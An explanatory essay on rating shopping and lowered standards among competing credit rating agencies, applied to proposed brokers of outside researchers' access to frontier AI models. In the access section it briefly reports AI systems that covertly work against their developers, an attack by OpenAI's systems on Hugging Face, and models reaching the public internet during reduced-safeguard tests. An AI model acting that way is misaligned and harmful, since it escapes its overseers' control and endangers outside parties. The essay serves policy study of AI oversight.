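# Rating shopping and lowered standards when certifiers compete for clients, applied to brokers of AI model access

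## What certifiers do and what an access broker would do

Rating shopping is the practice of asking several certifiers for a judgement and using only the most favourable one. The name comes from credit ratings. Suppose a company wants to borrow $100 million by selling a ten-year bond, a tradable promise to repay with interest. It asks three rating agencies how likely it is to repay and receives preliminary grades of A, A-minus and BBB-plus. The company hires the first agency and publishes the A. Investors see that grade, from a reputable agency, but not the other two. If each higher grade lowers the interest rate by 0.1 percentage points, publishing the best grade instead of the middle one saves the company $100,000 a year, and investors receive that much less for taking the same risk.

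The agency in this example is a certifier, a body whose judgement (a rating, a pass, an approval) others rely on because they cannot check for themselves. The company is the client, the party that chooses or pays the certifier and is often the one being judged. The investors are relying parties, who act on the judgement or suffer if it is wrong. Certifiers exist because sellers usually know more than buyers. A borrower knows its own debts and order book, but a pension fund with two thousand bonds cannot study every borrower. One agency can do the work for all the funds, so that they don't each waste effort repeating it. Sound borrowers also gain, because lenders who could not tell them from risky ones would charge both the same interest rate.

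A credit rating summarizes an agency's study as a position on a scale. S&P and Fitch, two of the three largest agencies, use letters from AAA down to D, for default, with plus and minus signs for finer steps. Moody's, the third, uses a different notation for much the same scale. Each step, such as from A to A-minus, is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB-minus or above count as investment grade, and many pension funds and insurers have rules that forbid or limit holdings below that line, so a single notch there can determine whether a large class of buyers may buy a bond at all.

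Under the issuer-pays model, the seller of a bond pays the agency that rates it. Investors originally paid instead. John Moody, who published the first bond ratings in 1909, sold them to investors in a printed manual, and the agencies relied mainly on subscriptions until the early 1970s. But subscribers could easily share the ratings with people who hadn't paid for them. Charging issuers solved that problem and let the agencies publish their ratings to everyone, but it also meant that issuers now chose which agency rated their bonds.

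When certifiers compete for clients, standards can slip in two ways. In rating shopping, the client picks the most favorable of several agencies' opinions, so the result is biased even though every agency may be honest. In catering, an agency relaxes its own standard to win or keep a client. Economists have studied both as causes of the inflated ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. The same worry now applies to independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that check AI developers against set criteria. It could also apply to brokers of outside researchers' access to advanced AI models, which is scarcer than certification.

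### How researchers get access today

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI among these developers. Anyone can download and study such a model without permission. The question of access concerns closed models, whose developers keep the weights on their own computers and let the public use the models only through an app or an application programming interface (API). An API lets a customer's software send queries to the model and receive answers.

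The public product is enough for many purposes. OpenAI's programme of free access for 100,000 academics, which Axios reported in *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), serves scientists and mathematicians who want to use the models in their own work. Researchers who want to study a model often need deeper access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, researchers send queries and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives researchers full access to the system, including its internal activity as it runs and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further).

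Researchers may also need a model with fewer safeguards. Public models refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters block others, so a test of whether a model could help with a cyberattack may measure only the refusals. Other questions concern unreleased models. Apollo Research, which evaluates whether AI systems covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on the final version come too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using the model internally. It cites an attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face. The causes of that attack lay much earlier in development than a final test would reach.

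Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers to learn what access they used and wanted. They found that lack of access frequently limited research, but that the access required differed greatly between research areas. Giving everyone the same access would therefore leave some projects without the access they need and expose more of the model than others need.

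Developers have reasons to limit outside access. Probabilities returned by a model can let an outsider work out its size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note, and a malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards for an actual attack. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. There have been accidents too. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during outside cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, including one run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that such security and privacy risks make it necessary to vet researchers before granting some kinds of access. Developers may also have a less creditable motive, since controlling access lets them favour research that suits their priorities and turn away research that might hurt their business.

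In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and concluded that the developers were the gatekeepers of their own access programmes. Applicants typically had to disclose their research plan and profile. OpenAI acknowledged that the outsiders it chose to test GPT-4 before release leaned towards English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain. Harrington and Vermeulen also cite researchers' strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped an application. A rejected researcher had no independent body to turn to, though none of this proves bad faith, and a company has to screen applicants somehow.

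OpenAI still vets and selects the members of its own network of outside testers, according to CyberScoop, and researchers applied directly to the company under its *Early access for safety testing* programme. OpenAI and Anthropic each let outside organisations apply for models with looser cybersecurity safeguards. Terms can differ sharply between organisations. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from late June 2026, one commenter wrote that Apollo Research could use Anthropic's Fable model only with strict filters on AI research switched on. Another pointed out that METR, a non-profit evaluator, had received OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions for a pre-release evaluation.

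The deepest access so far goes to a handful of organisations. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Two months later OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo is sending six people for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce agreed to six weeks on site (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). NPR reported complaints that this fell short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the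 company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI also picked the assessors and published the protocols, which cover disputes and the timing of publication.

Governments act mostly as testers. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*), and its US counterpart tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Officials may also be gaining a say over other people's access. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* suggested that outsiders might now need government approval to use an unreleased model. The think tank Third Way goes further and says government already holds a standing veto over which models reach the market.

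### The tasks of an access broker

An access broker would be an organisation between AI developers and outside researchers that decides, or advises on, who gets what access and on what conditions. Suppose a university team wants to find out how much further training it takes to undo a model's safety training. The broker would first vet the team, checking who the applicants are, whether they have the skill to do the work safely, whether their university supports them, and whether the project makes sense. It would then set security requirements to keep the model, its weights and confidential information from being leaked or misused through the team's access. Hurel and colleagues list principles that these requirements could follow, such as giving each user the least access the work requires and ending it on a fixed date. Their framework assigns every control to the developer, the evaluator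 or both, and a broker would take over part of that work.

Next the broker would match the project to a model. This team needs to fine-tune, so the public app would not work, but last year's model might work as well as an unreleased one and would put less at risk. The public version suits other projects. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a company might offer researchers a slightly different model from the one its customers use, so they would have people who study a released product test it through the ordinary interface. Finally, the broker would settle disputes. The developer might accuse the team of straying from its plan. It might also ask the team to delay publication until engineers have fixed a flaw, and the team might think the delay too long. An applicant might also contest a refusal.

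The idea of handing such decisions to an outsider is several years old. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, written when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the leading example of a model behind an API, suggested that the company could delegate some of its decisions to "a trusted and neutral third party". This was only a precursor to the access broker, because Shevlane meant decisions about which applications of the model to permit. In 2022 Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford proposed something closer, a review board for foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build products). As Harrington and Vermeulen describe the plan, researchers would submit their goals, the access they want and an ethics statement, and the board would recommend projects to the developer, who could still refuse.

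Harrington and Vermeulen would take the final decision on access away from developers. They propose an independent mechanism that selects and vets researchers, provides subsidised API access and authorises the use of models, data and documents. A public body or an industry-funded organisation could run it as a voluntary scheme, but they doubt that all developers would cooperate and think a law may be necessary. They base the proposal on Article 40(4) of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms. A platform may refuse only if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously weaken its security or the protection of confidential information.

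As of December 2026, no organisation appears to do all these jobs for frontier models, and full access brokers remain proposals, but parts of the work have precedents. The US National Science Foundation's pilot of a National AI Research Resource allocates computing power based on researchers' applications, and European regulators are responsible for vetting researchers who want platform data. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits. This resembles an access broker, except that the clearinghouse would choose who examines a developer rather than which researchers may work with a model. Since brokers have no track record, any forecast of how they would behave in competition has to rest on the mechanisms of shopping and catering and on what happened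 in other trades.

The comparison with bond ratings needs some care, because the parties do not line up one to one.

| | Bond rating | Brokered access |
|---|---|---|
| Party under judgement | Company selling the bond | Researcher applying for access |
| Client | The same company, which chooses and pays | The researcher, the developer or both, depending on who chooses and who pays |
| Certifier | Rating agency | Access broker |
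| Relying party | Investors | The developer and the public |
| Harm if the judgement is too lenient | Investors carry more risk than the grade implies | Leaked weights or secrets, or misuse of a model with few safeguards |
| Harm if it is too strict | A sound borrower pays too much interest | Useful or critical research does not happen |

If researchers may choose among brokers, they are in the same position as the company with three preliminary grades. If the developer appoints and pays the broker, the developer is the client, and it wants its secrets kept safe and may also want its critics kept out. A developer can therefore be the broker's client and also rely on its decisions, whereas an ordinary bond investor relies on a rating that the issuer pays for.

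Whoever sets up brokered access must also decide how many brokers to have. With a single broker, nobody can shop for a lenient judgement, but a slow or narrow-minded one would delay the whole field, and an applicant it wrongly rejected would have no other broker to apply to. Several brokers could specialise and work faster. Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose a system of this kind, which Harrington and Vermeulen also describe. Several organisations would each receive an API key, authorise researchers in their own networks to use it, and remain responsible for misuse. A researcher rejected by one organisation could then apply to another.

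## Rating shopping when every certifier is honest

Published ratings can be too high even if every agency reports exactly what it believes. Suppose the company in the earlier example, with preliminary grades of A, A-minus and BBB-plus, deserves an A-minus. One agency rated it a notch too high, one was right, and one rated it a notch too low. The errors average zero, so the agencies as a group are not lenient, but investors see only the A, which is a notch too high.

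Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, built a model of the ratings market around this effect. Several agencies each estimate an asset's value and report their estimates truthfully. The estimates are noisy but unbiased, meaning that their errors would average out to zero over many assets. The issuer publishes only the most favourable rating and then auctions the asset. Investors take that rating at face value, without considering that the issuer may have withheld others. Because the published rating is the highest of several, its error is more likely to be positive than negative, and investors pay too much on average.

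Rating shopping inflates ratings more when assets are complex. Agencies studying a plain bond from a well-known company will reach nearly the same answer, so the issuer gains little by choosing among them. They are more likely to disagree about a security assembled from thousands of mortgages, and the highest rating may then be well above the security's true quality. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why ratings became inflated shortly before 2008, although issuers had paid for them since the 1970s. Until shortly before the crisis, upgrades were more common than downgrades, which suggests that earlier ratings were not inflated. In their view, issuers had been able to shop for ratings all along, but doing so became worthwhile only once assets were complicated enough.

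### How large the bias is

Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate one notch too high or one notch too low. A single agency is right on average. With two independent agencies, at least one rating is too high in three of the four equally likely combinations, and the issuer publishes that one. It has to publish a low rating only when both are too low, so the average published error is half a notch upwards. With three agencies, at least one rating is too high in seven of the eight combinations, and the average error rises to three quarters of a notch.

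Real errors vary in size, so a more realistic assumption is that they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one notch, which puts about two thirds of ratings within a notch of the truth. The larger of two errors equals their average plus half the gap between them. Because the errors are unbiased, their average is zero in expectation, so the bias is half the expected gap. Two independent errors differ by 2/√π, or about 1.13 notches, on average, so the higher of two ratings is on average about 0.56 notch too high. For the highest of three, the figure is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85 notch.

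Smith and Winkler studied the same effect in decision-making in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). A manager who always picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their figures rise to 1.03 standard deviations for the best of four and 1.54 for the best of ten (reproduced in Ben-Haim, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, 2019), with each further option adding less than the one before.

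The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation, which is why complexity matters to an issuer. In the earlier example, a notch was worth $100,000 a year. If agencies typically err by a full notch, a second rating is worth about $56,000 a year to a company that can hide the worse one. If they err by a tenth of a notch, it is worth $5,600, which may be too little to justify requesting it.

Shopping can matter even more when a rule depends on a single cutoff. If a bond's true quality is one notch below investment grade, one agency will mistakenly rate it investment grade about 16% of the time. If the issuer can use the better of two independent ratings, the chance rises to 29%, and with three it rises to 40%. The same arithmetic applies to any pass-or-fail judgement, including a broker's approval of a researcher.

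All these figures assume that the agencies' errors are independent, which overstates the gain from shopping. Agencies read the same accounts and often use similar data and methods, so each agency's error has a part that all the agencies share and a part of its own. An issuer can gain only from the part that differs. If all the agencies overestimate future house prices, for instance, every mortgage rating will be too high, whichever agency the issuer chooses. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), the part that differs has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ), and the bias from shopping shrinks by the same factor. The exact formulas for two and three ratings in *Moments of Maximum* (Finch, 2019) give the same result.

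| Ratings the issuer can choose from | Bias with independent errors | Bias with correlation 0.5 | Bias with correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 notch | 0.40 notch | 0.18 notch |
| 3 | 0.85 notch | 0.60 notch | 0.27 notch |
| 4 | 1.03 notches | 0.73 notch | 0.33 notch |

High correlation does not make the ratings accurate, of course. A shared mistake misleads investors whether or not anybody shops.

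### Would investors see through it?

The weakest premise in Skreta and Veldkamp's model is that investors take published ratings at face value. Professional investors know that issuers choose their agencies, so they might pay less for a bond that carries only one rating.

Some investors have little reason to question a rating. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) divide investors into sophisticated ones, such as hedge funds, and trusting ones, such as pension fund managers whose pay barely depends on how the investment performs. Rules that require a good rating also weaken the incentive to question it, since a manager who needs an investment-grade bond may care more about the grade than about its accuracy.

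But shopping can persist even if every investor is fully rational. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, assume that agencies are truthful and that investors draw the correct conclusion from everything they see. The result depends on whether investors can see which agencies the issuer approached.

Suppose investors know that an issuer bought two ratings and published only one. An issuer would publish a good rating, and it would also publish a middling one to avoid being mistaken for an issuer with a terrible one. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade, a process economists call unravelling, until investors assume that any unpublished rating is the worst possible. Hiding a rating then gains the issuer nothing, so it publishes every rating it bought.

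The argument fails if investors cannot see which agencies the issuer approached. A missing rating may be a bad one that the issuer withheld, or one it never requested. In one of Sangiorgi and Spatt's numerical examples of this case, a project costs 1 and returns 2 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Only 40% of projects are good, so an unrated project is worth 0.80 and nobody should fund it. Two agencies can each rate the project high or low, and each is right 90% of the time. One high rating, taken at face value, raises the project's value to 1.71, and two raise it to 1.96. A high and a low rating cancel out and leave it at 0.80.

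In the paper's equilibrium, an issuer that gets a high first rating buys a second one 68% of the time and publishes it only if it is also high. Investors who see a single high rating can infer a 31% chance that the issuer is hiding a low one, so they pay 1.43 instead of 1.71. The lower price is justified because projects with a single published high rating fail 29% of the time, compared with 14% if issuers hid nothing.

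These investors break even on average, but the hidden ratings still do damage. An issuer with one high and one low rating goes ahead with a project worth 0.80 that costs 1 to build. An issuer that bought only one rating has to sell at a discount, because investors cannot tell it from one that is hiding a low rating. Issuers also buy more ratings than the decision warrants. But the agencies can profit from the secrecy. A rating is worth more to a client who may discard it without disclosing it, and Sangiorgi and Spatt show that an agency able to choose whether its dealings are disclosed may keep them private and charge a higher fee.

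Secrecy of this kind was normal before the crisis. Bolton and colleagues report that an issuer typically paid an agency's fee only if it used the agency's rating, so it could turn down an unwelcome rating without paying. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, acknowledged in 2008 that there was a lot of rating shopping and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired.

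The evidence suggests that many investors apply a discount. Kronlund, in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (2019), estimated how generous each agency tended to be towards each company relative to other agencies. New corporate bonds were more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that favoured the company, especially when a bond had only one rating. Issuers also often delayed a less favourable rating until after they had sold the bond. Both patterns were strongest for complex bonds, as Skreta and Veldkamp's theory predicts. Bonds with flattering ratings were more likely to default, but investors demanded higher yields on them.

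He, Qian and Strahan (2016), in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?*, found something similar in mortgage-backed securities, which issuers divide into slices called tranches that carry different amounts of risk. Below the AAA grade, tranches with one rating lost more than tranches with several. The initial yield on single-rated tranches also predicted later losses, so investors evidently knew something that the rating did not reflect. But 93% of AAA tranches had two or three AAA ratings, and the ratings agreed 97% of the time. Issuers therefore probably hid few lower ratings, so shopping alone is a poor explanation for AAA ratings that proved too high. A shared error or catering by the agencies could explain them.

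None of this research observes shopping directly. Bae, Driss and Roberts (2017), in *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?*, reviewed the literature and judged the evidence for shopping weak overall, probably because the secrecy that makes shopping possible also keeps researchers from seeing the ratings that issuers requested and then dropped.

### What shopping requires

At least in the models, shopping causes bias only when there are several certifiers, they disagree, and their refusals stay hidden.

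A client with only one certifier available can't choose between certifiers. Bolton and colleagues find that a market with one agency can for this reason work better than a market with two, although two agencies could tell investors more. Strictly, rating shopping depends on the number of separate judgements, not the number of organisations. Sangiorgi and Spatt compare it to an exam that candidates may retake, reporting only their best score. One institution with such a system told them that people there often retook exams. Candidates can gain from retaking an exam even with a single examiner, if luck varies from one sitting to the next.

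The bias arises only if errors cause agencies to disagree. If every agency could measure quality perfectly, a second rating would repeat the first and nobody would pay for it. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, shopping can occur at any level of accuracy short of perfect, provided that ratings are cheap enough and the mix of good and bad projects is right.

Unravelling exposes hidden refusals only if relying parties know that a grade exists and assume the worst when it is not published. Trusting investors might ignore a missing grade even when they could see that it was missing. As a remedy, publishing the refused grade would therefore be safer than publishing only the fact that the client asked for one.

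### Shopping and second opinions

A client may have a good reason to turn to another certifier. Certifiers make mistakes, and a rule against asking a second certifier would leave those mistakes uncorrected.

Smith and Winkler's own article is a small example. *Management Science* had vetted and published it, and most readers rely on that vetting because they will not rerun the calculations. The figure of 0.85 for three equally good options was correct, but in the table for options of unequal value, 15 of the 16 figures for expected disappointment were wrong. For options one standard deviation apart, the table gave 0.22. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the error, which was in their simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, raised the figure to 0.54 and printed the wrong and corrected columns side by side.

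This second look was legitimate because others could verify the error and still see the first answer. A company whose rating agency had counted the same loan twice would have an equally good case for going to another agency. The company would profit from the higher grade, but that is no objection if investors can see the first grade and the mistake.

Most disagreements are less clear-cut. An agency may have taken a gloomier view of next year's sales, and nobody can prove it wrong in advance. A second opinion is still useful if the client publishes both. If the agencies' errors are independent and typically one notch, the average of the two ratings is unbiased and has a typical error (the root mean square) of 0.71 notch, down from 1 for a single rating. If the client publishes only the better rating, the typical error is 1 notch, so an investor who takes it at face value is no better off than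 with a single agency. An investor who knows that it is the better of two can subtract the average bias of 0.56 notch, but still faces a typical error of 0.83 because the client withheld the other rating.

Publishing every rating does not remove all bias, because clients contest only the ratings they consider too low. Suppose a company knows what rating it deserves, asks a second agency only when the first rates it lower than that, and publishes every rating it receives. An investor who averages the published ratings will still overrate such companies by about 0.2 notch. That is much less than 0.56, but an appeals system that only clients can start will correct only the errors that hurt them.

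Fitch's role in the corporate bond market falls between a second opinion and shopping. Bae and colleagues cite research on bonds that Moody's and S&P placed on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, where a rating from Fitch acted as a tiebreaker. Investors could see that the first two agencies disagreed, which an issuer shopping for ratings would have hidden. However, the issuer decided whether to ask Fitch, and Fitch's ratings were more optimistic on average, so the issuer had good reason to expect Fitch to rate the bond investment grade.

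## Certifiers who lower their standards, and how far reputation restrains them

In catering, unlike shopping, the certifier lowers its own standard. Suppose the third agency in the running example still thinks the company deserves BBB-plus but offers an A because it expects to lose the job otherwise. If agencies do this regularly, ratings are too high on average even if clients publish all of them. Forcing companies to publish every rating would therefore expose shopping but not catering, because three inflated A grades look like agreement.

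An agency can favor its clients without lying outright. Analysts adjust the results of their statistical models before settling on a grade, and Bolton and colleagues cite research in which those adjustments tended to raise the grade. An agency can also investigate less thoroughly. In *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013) model a rating whose quality depends on effort outsiders cannot observe, and find that ratings are less accurate when there is more competition.

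Before the crisis, an issuer could turn down an honest low grade without paying for it, which added to the agencies' temptation to inflate grades. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) points out that rated firms still pay for their ratings, despite long-standing concern about conflicts of interest.

### The reputation argument

Agencies reply that catering would be bad business. Issuers pay for ratings because investors believe them, so an agency that investors stop believing has little left to sell. The argument amounts to an inequality. A certifier stays honest if

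p × V > F

where p is the chance that relying parties detect its leniency, V is the present value of the future profit it would then lose, and F is the extra fee it can earn now by being lenient.

In an invented example, a rating agency makes a profit of $10 million a year and expects to do so indefinitely. Discounted at 10% a year, that profit is worth $10 million/0.10 = $100 million today. A client offers an extra fee of $12 million for a generous grade. If there is a 20% chance that investors find out and abandon the agency, the expected loss is $20 million, so the agency should refuse.

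Now a rival enters the market and takes half the profit. The agency's remaining profit of 5 a year is worth 50, so the expected loss falls to 10 and leniency becomes profitable, even if the managers are no greedier than before.

The result is the same if the client makes the offer every year. Before the rival enters, staying honest is worth 100 to the agency, and being lenient until caught is worth about 71. After the rival enters, staying honest is worth 50, and being lenient until caught is worth about 57.

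### What else changes when a rival enters

In the example, the extra fee stays at 12 after entry. If competition also halved the fee, to 6, the expected loss of 10 would still be enough to keep the agency honest. Whether it stays honest depends on the ratio of future profit to the extra fee, which must be more than five when the chance of detection is 20%.

But competition can also make it more expensive for an agency to refuse a client, because the client may go to a rival and take years of future fees with it. Large clients have the most leverage. In a sample of subprime mortgage securities that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. Bolton and colleagues' model predicts more rating inflation for issuers that bring repeat business or larger deals.

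The chance of detection varies too. Because a sound bond can default through bad luck and a poor one can be repaid, investors may need a long record to tell whether an agency is lenient. *Believe Only What You See*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, argues that investors can verify bond ratings but effectively cannot verify ratings of structured finance, the securities built from pools of loans, partly because these are newer and more complex. If the chance of detection is only 5%, an agency that would lose 100 if caught can still expect to profit from a lenient rating that earns a fee above 5.

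A certifier caught lowering its standards does not always lose all its business. The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 embarrassed both its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and the three large rating agencies, which had rated its debt investment grade until days before the bankruptcy. Andersen, which also faced a criminal prosecution, did not survive as an audit firm, but the rating agencies went on to earn record profits.

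A rival might make an agency less willing to give lenient ratings. If the only agency in a market is caught being lenient, issuers may keep using it because they still need a rating. Suppose it would lose only 40 of its 100 in future profit. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss is 8, so it accepts the fee of 12. After an honest rival enters, the agency's future profit falls to 50, but it would lose all of that if caught, because clients and investors can switch. The rival's lower grades for similar bonds may also make leniency easier to spot. If they raise the chance of detection to 30%, the expected loss is 15, and the agency refuses the fee.

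| Invented case | Profit at stake | Chance of detection | Expected loss | Extra fee | Better choice for the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, which loses everything if caught | 100 | 20% | 20 | 12 | Honesty |
| A rival halves the profit | 50 | 20% | 10 | 12 | Leniency |
| A rival halves both the profit and the extra fee | 50 | 20% | 10 | 6 | Honesty |
| One agency, which keeps most clients if caught | 40 | 20% | 8 | 12 | Leniency |
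| An honest rival exposes errors and takes the clients | 50 | 30% | 15 | 12 | Honesty |

Bolton and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their main model. They add that an agency might gain business when its rival is caught, which would make honesty even more valuable. But all of this depends on the rival being honest. If both agencies are lenient, a disappointed investor has no stricter agency to turn to.

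### Trusting investors and a second agency

In Bolton and colleagues' model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Only bad investments default, and not all of them do. The agency receives a private signal, which is right more often than not, and reports "good" or "bad". The issuer sees the report before paying and buys it only if it is good, so the agency will call every investment good if the fee exceeds what it expects to lose from damage to its reputation. That damage occurs only when an investment defaults and investors learn whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. Bolton and colleagues concede that this assumption is somewhat extreme, and it makes reputation a stronger restraint than it would be in practice.

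Investors can buy one unit or two, and the second is worth buying only if the investment is probably good. Trusting investors believe the report, while sophisticated investors work out the agency's incentives and ignore a good report that it would have issued whatever the investment's quality. When the agency inflates, the issuer sets a high price that only trusting investors will pay, and each of them buys two units. Sophisticated investors stay away, which protects only them. The more trusting investors there are, the more a good report is worth and the more the agency is tempted to inflate. This market is worse off with inflated ratings than with no agencies.

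A second agency can do harm even if both are honest. If each is right 90% of the time, they disagree on 18% of investments. Two conflicting reports cancel out, so the investment is again equally likely to be good or bad, and nobody should buy a second unit. But the issuer hides the bad report and charges a high price. Trusting investors then buy two units, while sophisticated investors, who should have bought one at a lower price, buy none. An honest monopoly does better in the model than an honest duopoly because a single agency leaves no conflicting report to hide.

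This harm comes from shopping. The model gives much less reason to blame competition for catering. A second good report adds less to the price than the first, so each of two agencies can charge less for an inflated rating, but each also has less future profit to protect. These effects cancel exactly in a two-period version of the model, where the penalty for being caught is the profit lost in the second period. With or without a competitor, an agency inflates in the first period if the weight it places on future profit, relative to current profit, is less than 1/p, where p is the chance of detection. If that chance is 20%, the threshold is five, as in the example above.

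If the loss from a damaged reputation is instead a fixed amount, in some cases a monopolist would inflate ratings and two competitors would not. The duopoly is then better, because inflation does more harm in the model than shopping. This can happen only if few investors are trusting, since otherwise the reward for inflating is too high in either market.

### Why standards slip in booms

Rating inflation is more likely in a boom because fewer borrowers default, so fewer bad ratings are exposed. In the invented example, halving the chance of detection to 10% cuts the expected loss from 20 to 10, which makes leniency profitable even without a rival. Investors who have seen few losses also check less carefully, and a rush of new securities brings agencies more fees.

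The beginning of a boom has the opposite effect, because an agency that expects years of good business has more to lose. This restraint weakens as the boom nears its end, so Bolton and colleagues expect ratings to be most inflated then. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro let the value of reputation vary with fees, default rates, expectations and competition for analysts. They also find that ratings are less accurate in booms, and they get a similar result when agencies compete.

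### Building a reputation in order to use it

A good reputation can give a certifier more reason to inflate its ratings. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, model a single agency that is either committed to the truth or opportunistic, and investors do not know which. The more they believe it is committed, the more issuers will pay for a high rating. A project with a low rating does not go ahead and earns the agency nothing. An opportunistic agency therefore has reason to rate accurately while it builds trust and then to sell inflated ratings. If the inflation is exposed, it has to earn trust again, and the cycle can repeat.

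Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, helps explain why reputation restrains an agency less when investors already trust it. Suppose 2% of an honest agency's top-rated securities default, compared with 10% of a lax agency's. Investors who are 50% sure that a new agency is honest should lower that to 17% after seeing one of its top-rated securities default. Investors who are 99% sure that a well-regarded agency is honest should lower that only to 95% after the same event.

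Mathis and colleagues find that reputation restrains a rating agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is lax, and it is certain to inflate ratings once its reputation is good enough. Other income helps because a scandal puts that at risk too. If the agency in the earlier example also made 10 a year from ordinary corporate bonds, it would have 200 to lose instead of 100. This added restraint disappears if investors regard the agency's failures with mortgage securities as irrelevant to its corporate ratings.

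Schorno (2013), in *An Examination of the Credit Rating Industry*, explains these "confidence cycles" by noting that an opportunistic agency is harder to detect when many projects in the economy fail. This is compatible with the account of booms, in which detection is hard because so few projects fail that there is little evidence against a lax agency. In very bad times, the agency can blame the economy for its errors.

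Agencies also have a reputation among issuers, who may value leniency. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, describe a model by Sivan Frenkel in which issuers know the quality of their own projects and can therefore recognise a lenient agency sooner than investors can. The agency can become known to issuers as lenient while investors still trust it. Something similar may have happened with commercial mortgage-backed securities. *Reputations and Credit Ratings* reports that S&P issued more optimistic ratings after its reputation suffered, and that issuers then hired it for more deals, though it recovered only part of its lost business.

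Even an agency that cares only about its reputation for accuracy may not report what it believes. Mariano (2008), in *Do Reputational Concerns Lead to Reliable Ratings?*, removes the conflict of interest and still finds distorted ratings. An agency without competitors may give too many bad ratings, because the rating cannot be proved wrong if nobody finances the project. Under tough competition, an agency may instead gamble on good ratings in the hope of overtaking its rivals, as Mariano explains in a column of the same title for the economics site VoxEU. New agencies need projects to go ahead so that they can build a record, and an honest bad rating may prevent that.

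### When rules reward the label

Reputation restrains an agency only if accuracy affects what its ratings are worth. Financial rules can make a rating valuable for what it allows investors to do, even if it is inaccurate. In 1936 US bank regulators restricted national banks to bonds that at least two rating manuals classed as investment grade. From 1975 the SEC let securities firms hold less capital against highly rated bonds if the rating came from an agency it recognised. Insurance and pension regulators adopted similar rules.

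A higher rating can easily be worth more than the fee for it. Jeon and Lovo give a typical fee for rating a new long-term corporate bond as 0.04% to 0.05% of the amount borrowed, or $40,000 to $50,000 for the $100 million bond in the running example. One notch was worth $100,000 a year for ten years in that example. A notch that lifted the bond to investment grade might be worth much more.

Opp, Opp and Harris (2013), in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, examine how rules that favor highly rated bonds affect a rating agency. Without such rules, the agency has to spend money investigating borrowers, because rational investors would pay nothing extra for a bond with an uninformative rating. A small regulatory advantage for highly rated bonds may make ratings more or less informative. If the advantage is large enough, the agency does better by giving out high ratings without investigating.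 Issuers still pay for these ratings because, under the rules, a high rating saves buyers money even if it is uninformative. This can happen without anyone being fooled, unlike the problem Bolton and colleagues describe, which involves trusting investors.

Such rules also protect an agency that has been caught. If buyers need its label whatever they think of its judgement, it may keep most of its income. In the earlier example, an agency that would lose only 30 of its income of 100 has an expected loss of 6, half the fee it could gain. The big agencies remained powerful after their failures in the 2008 crisis, which Jeon and Lovo count as evidence that they sell regulatory permits. On that view, competition could also lead to a race to the bottom, because if one agency's permit is as good as another's, the obvious ways to attract clients are leniency and price. The threat of losing official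 recognition could restore the restraint, but only if the regulator would carry it out.

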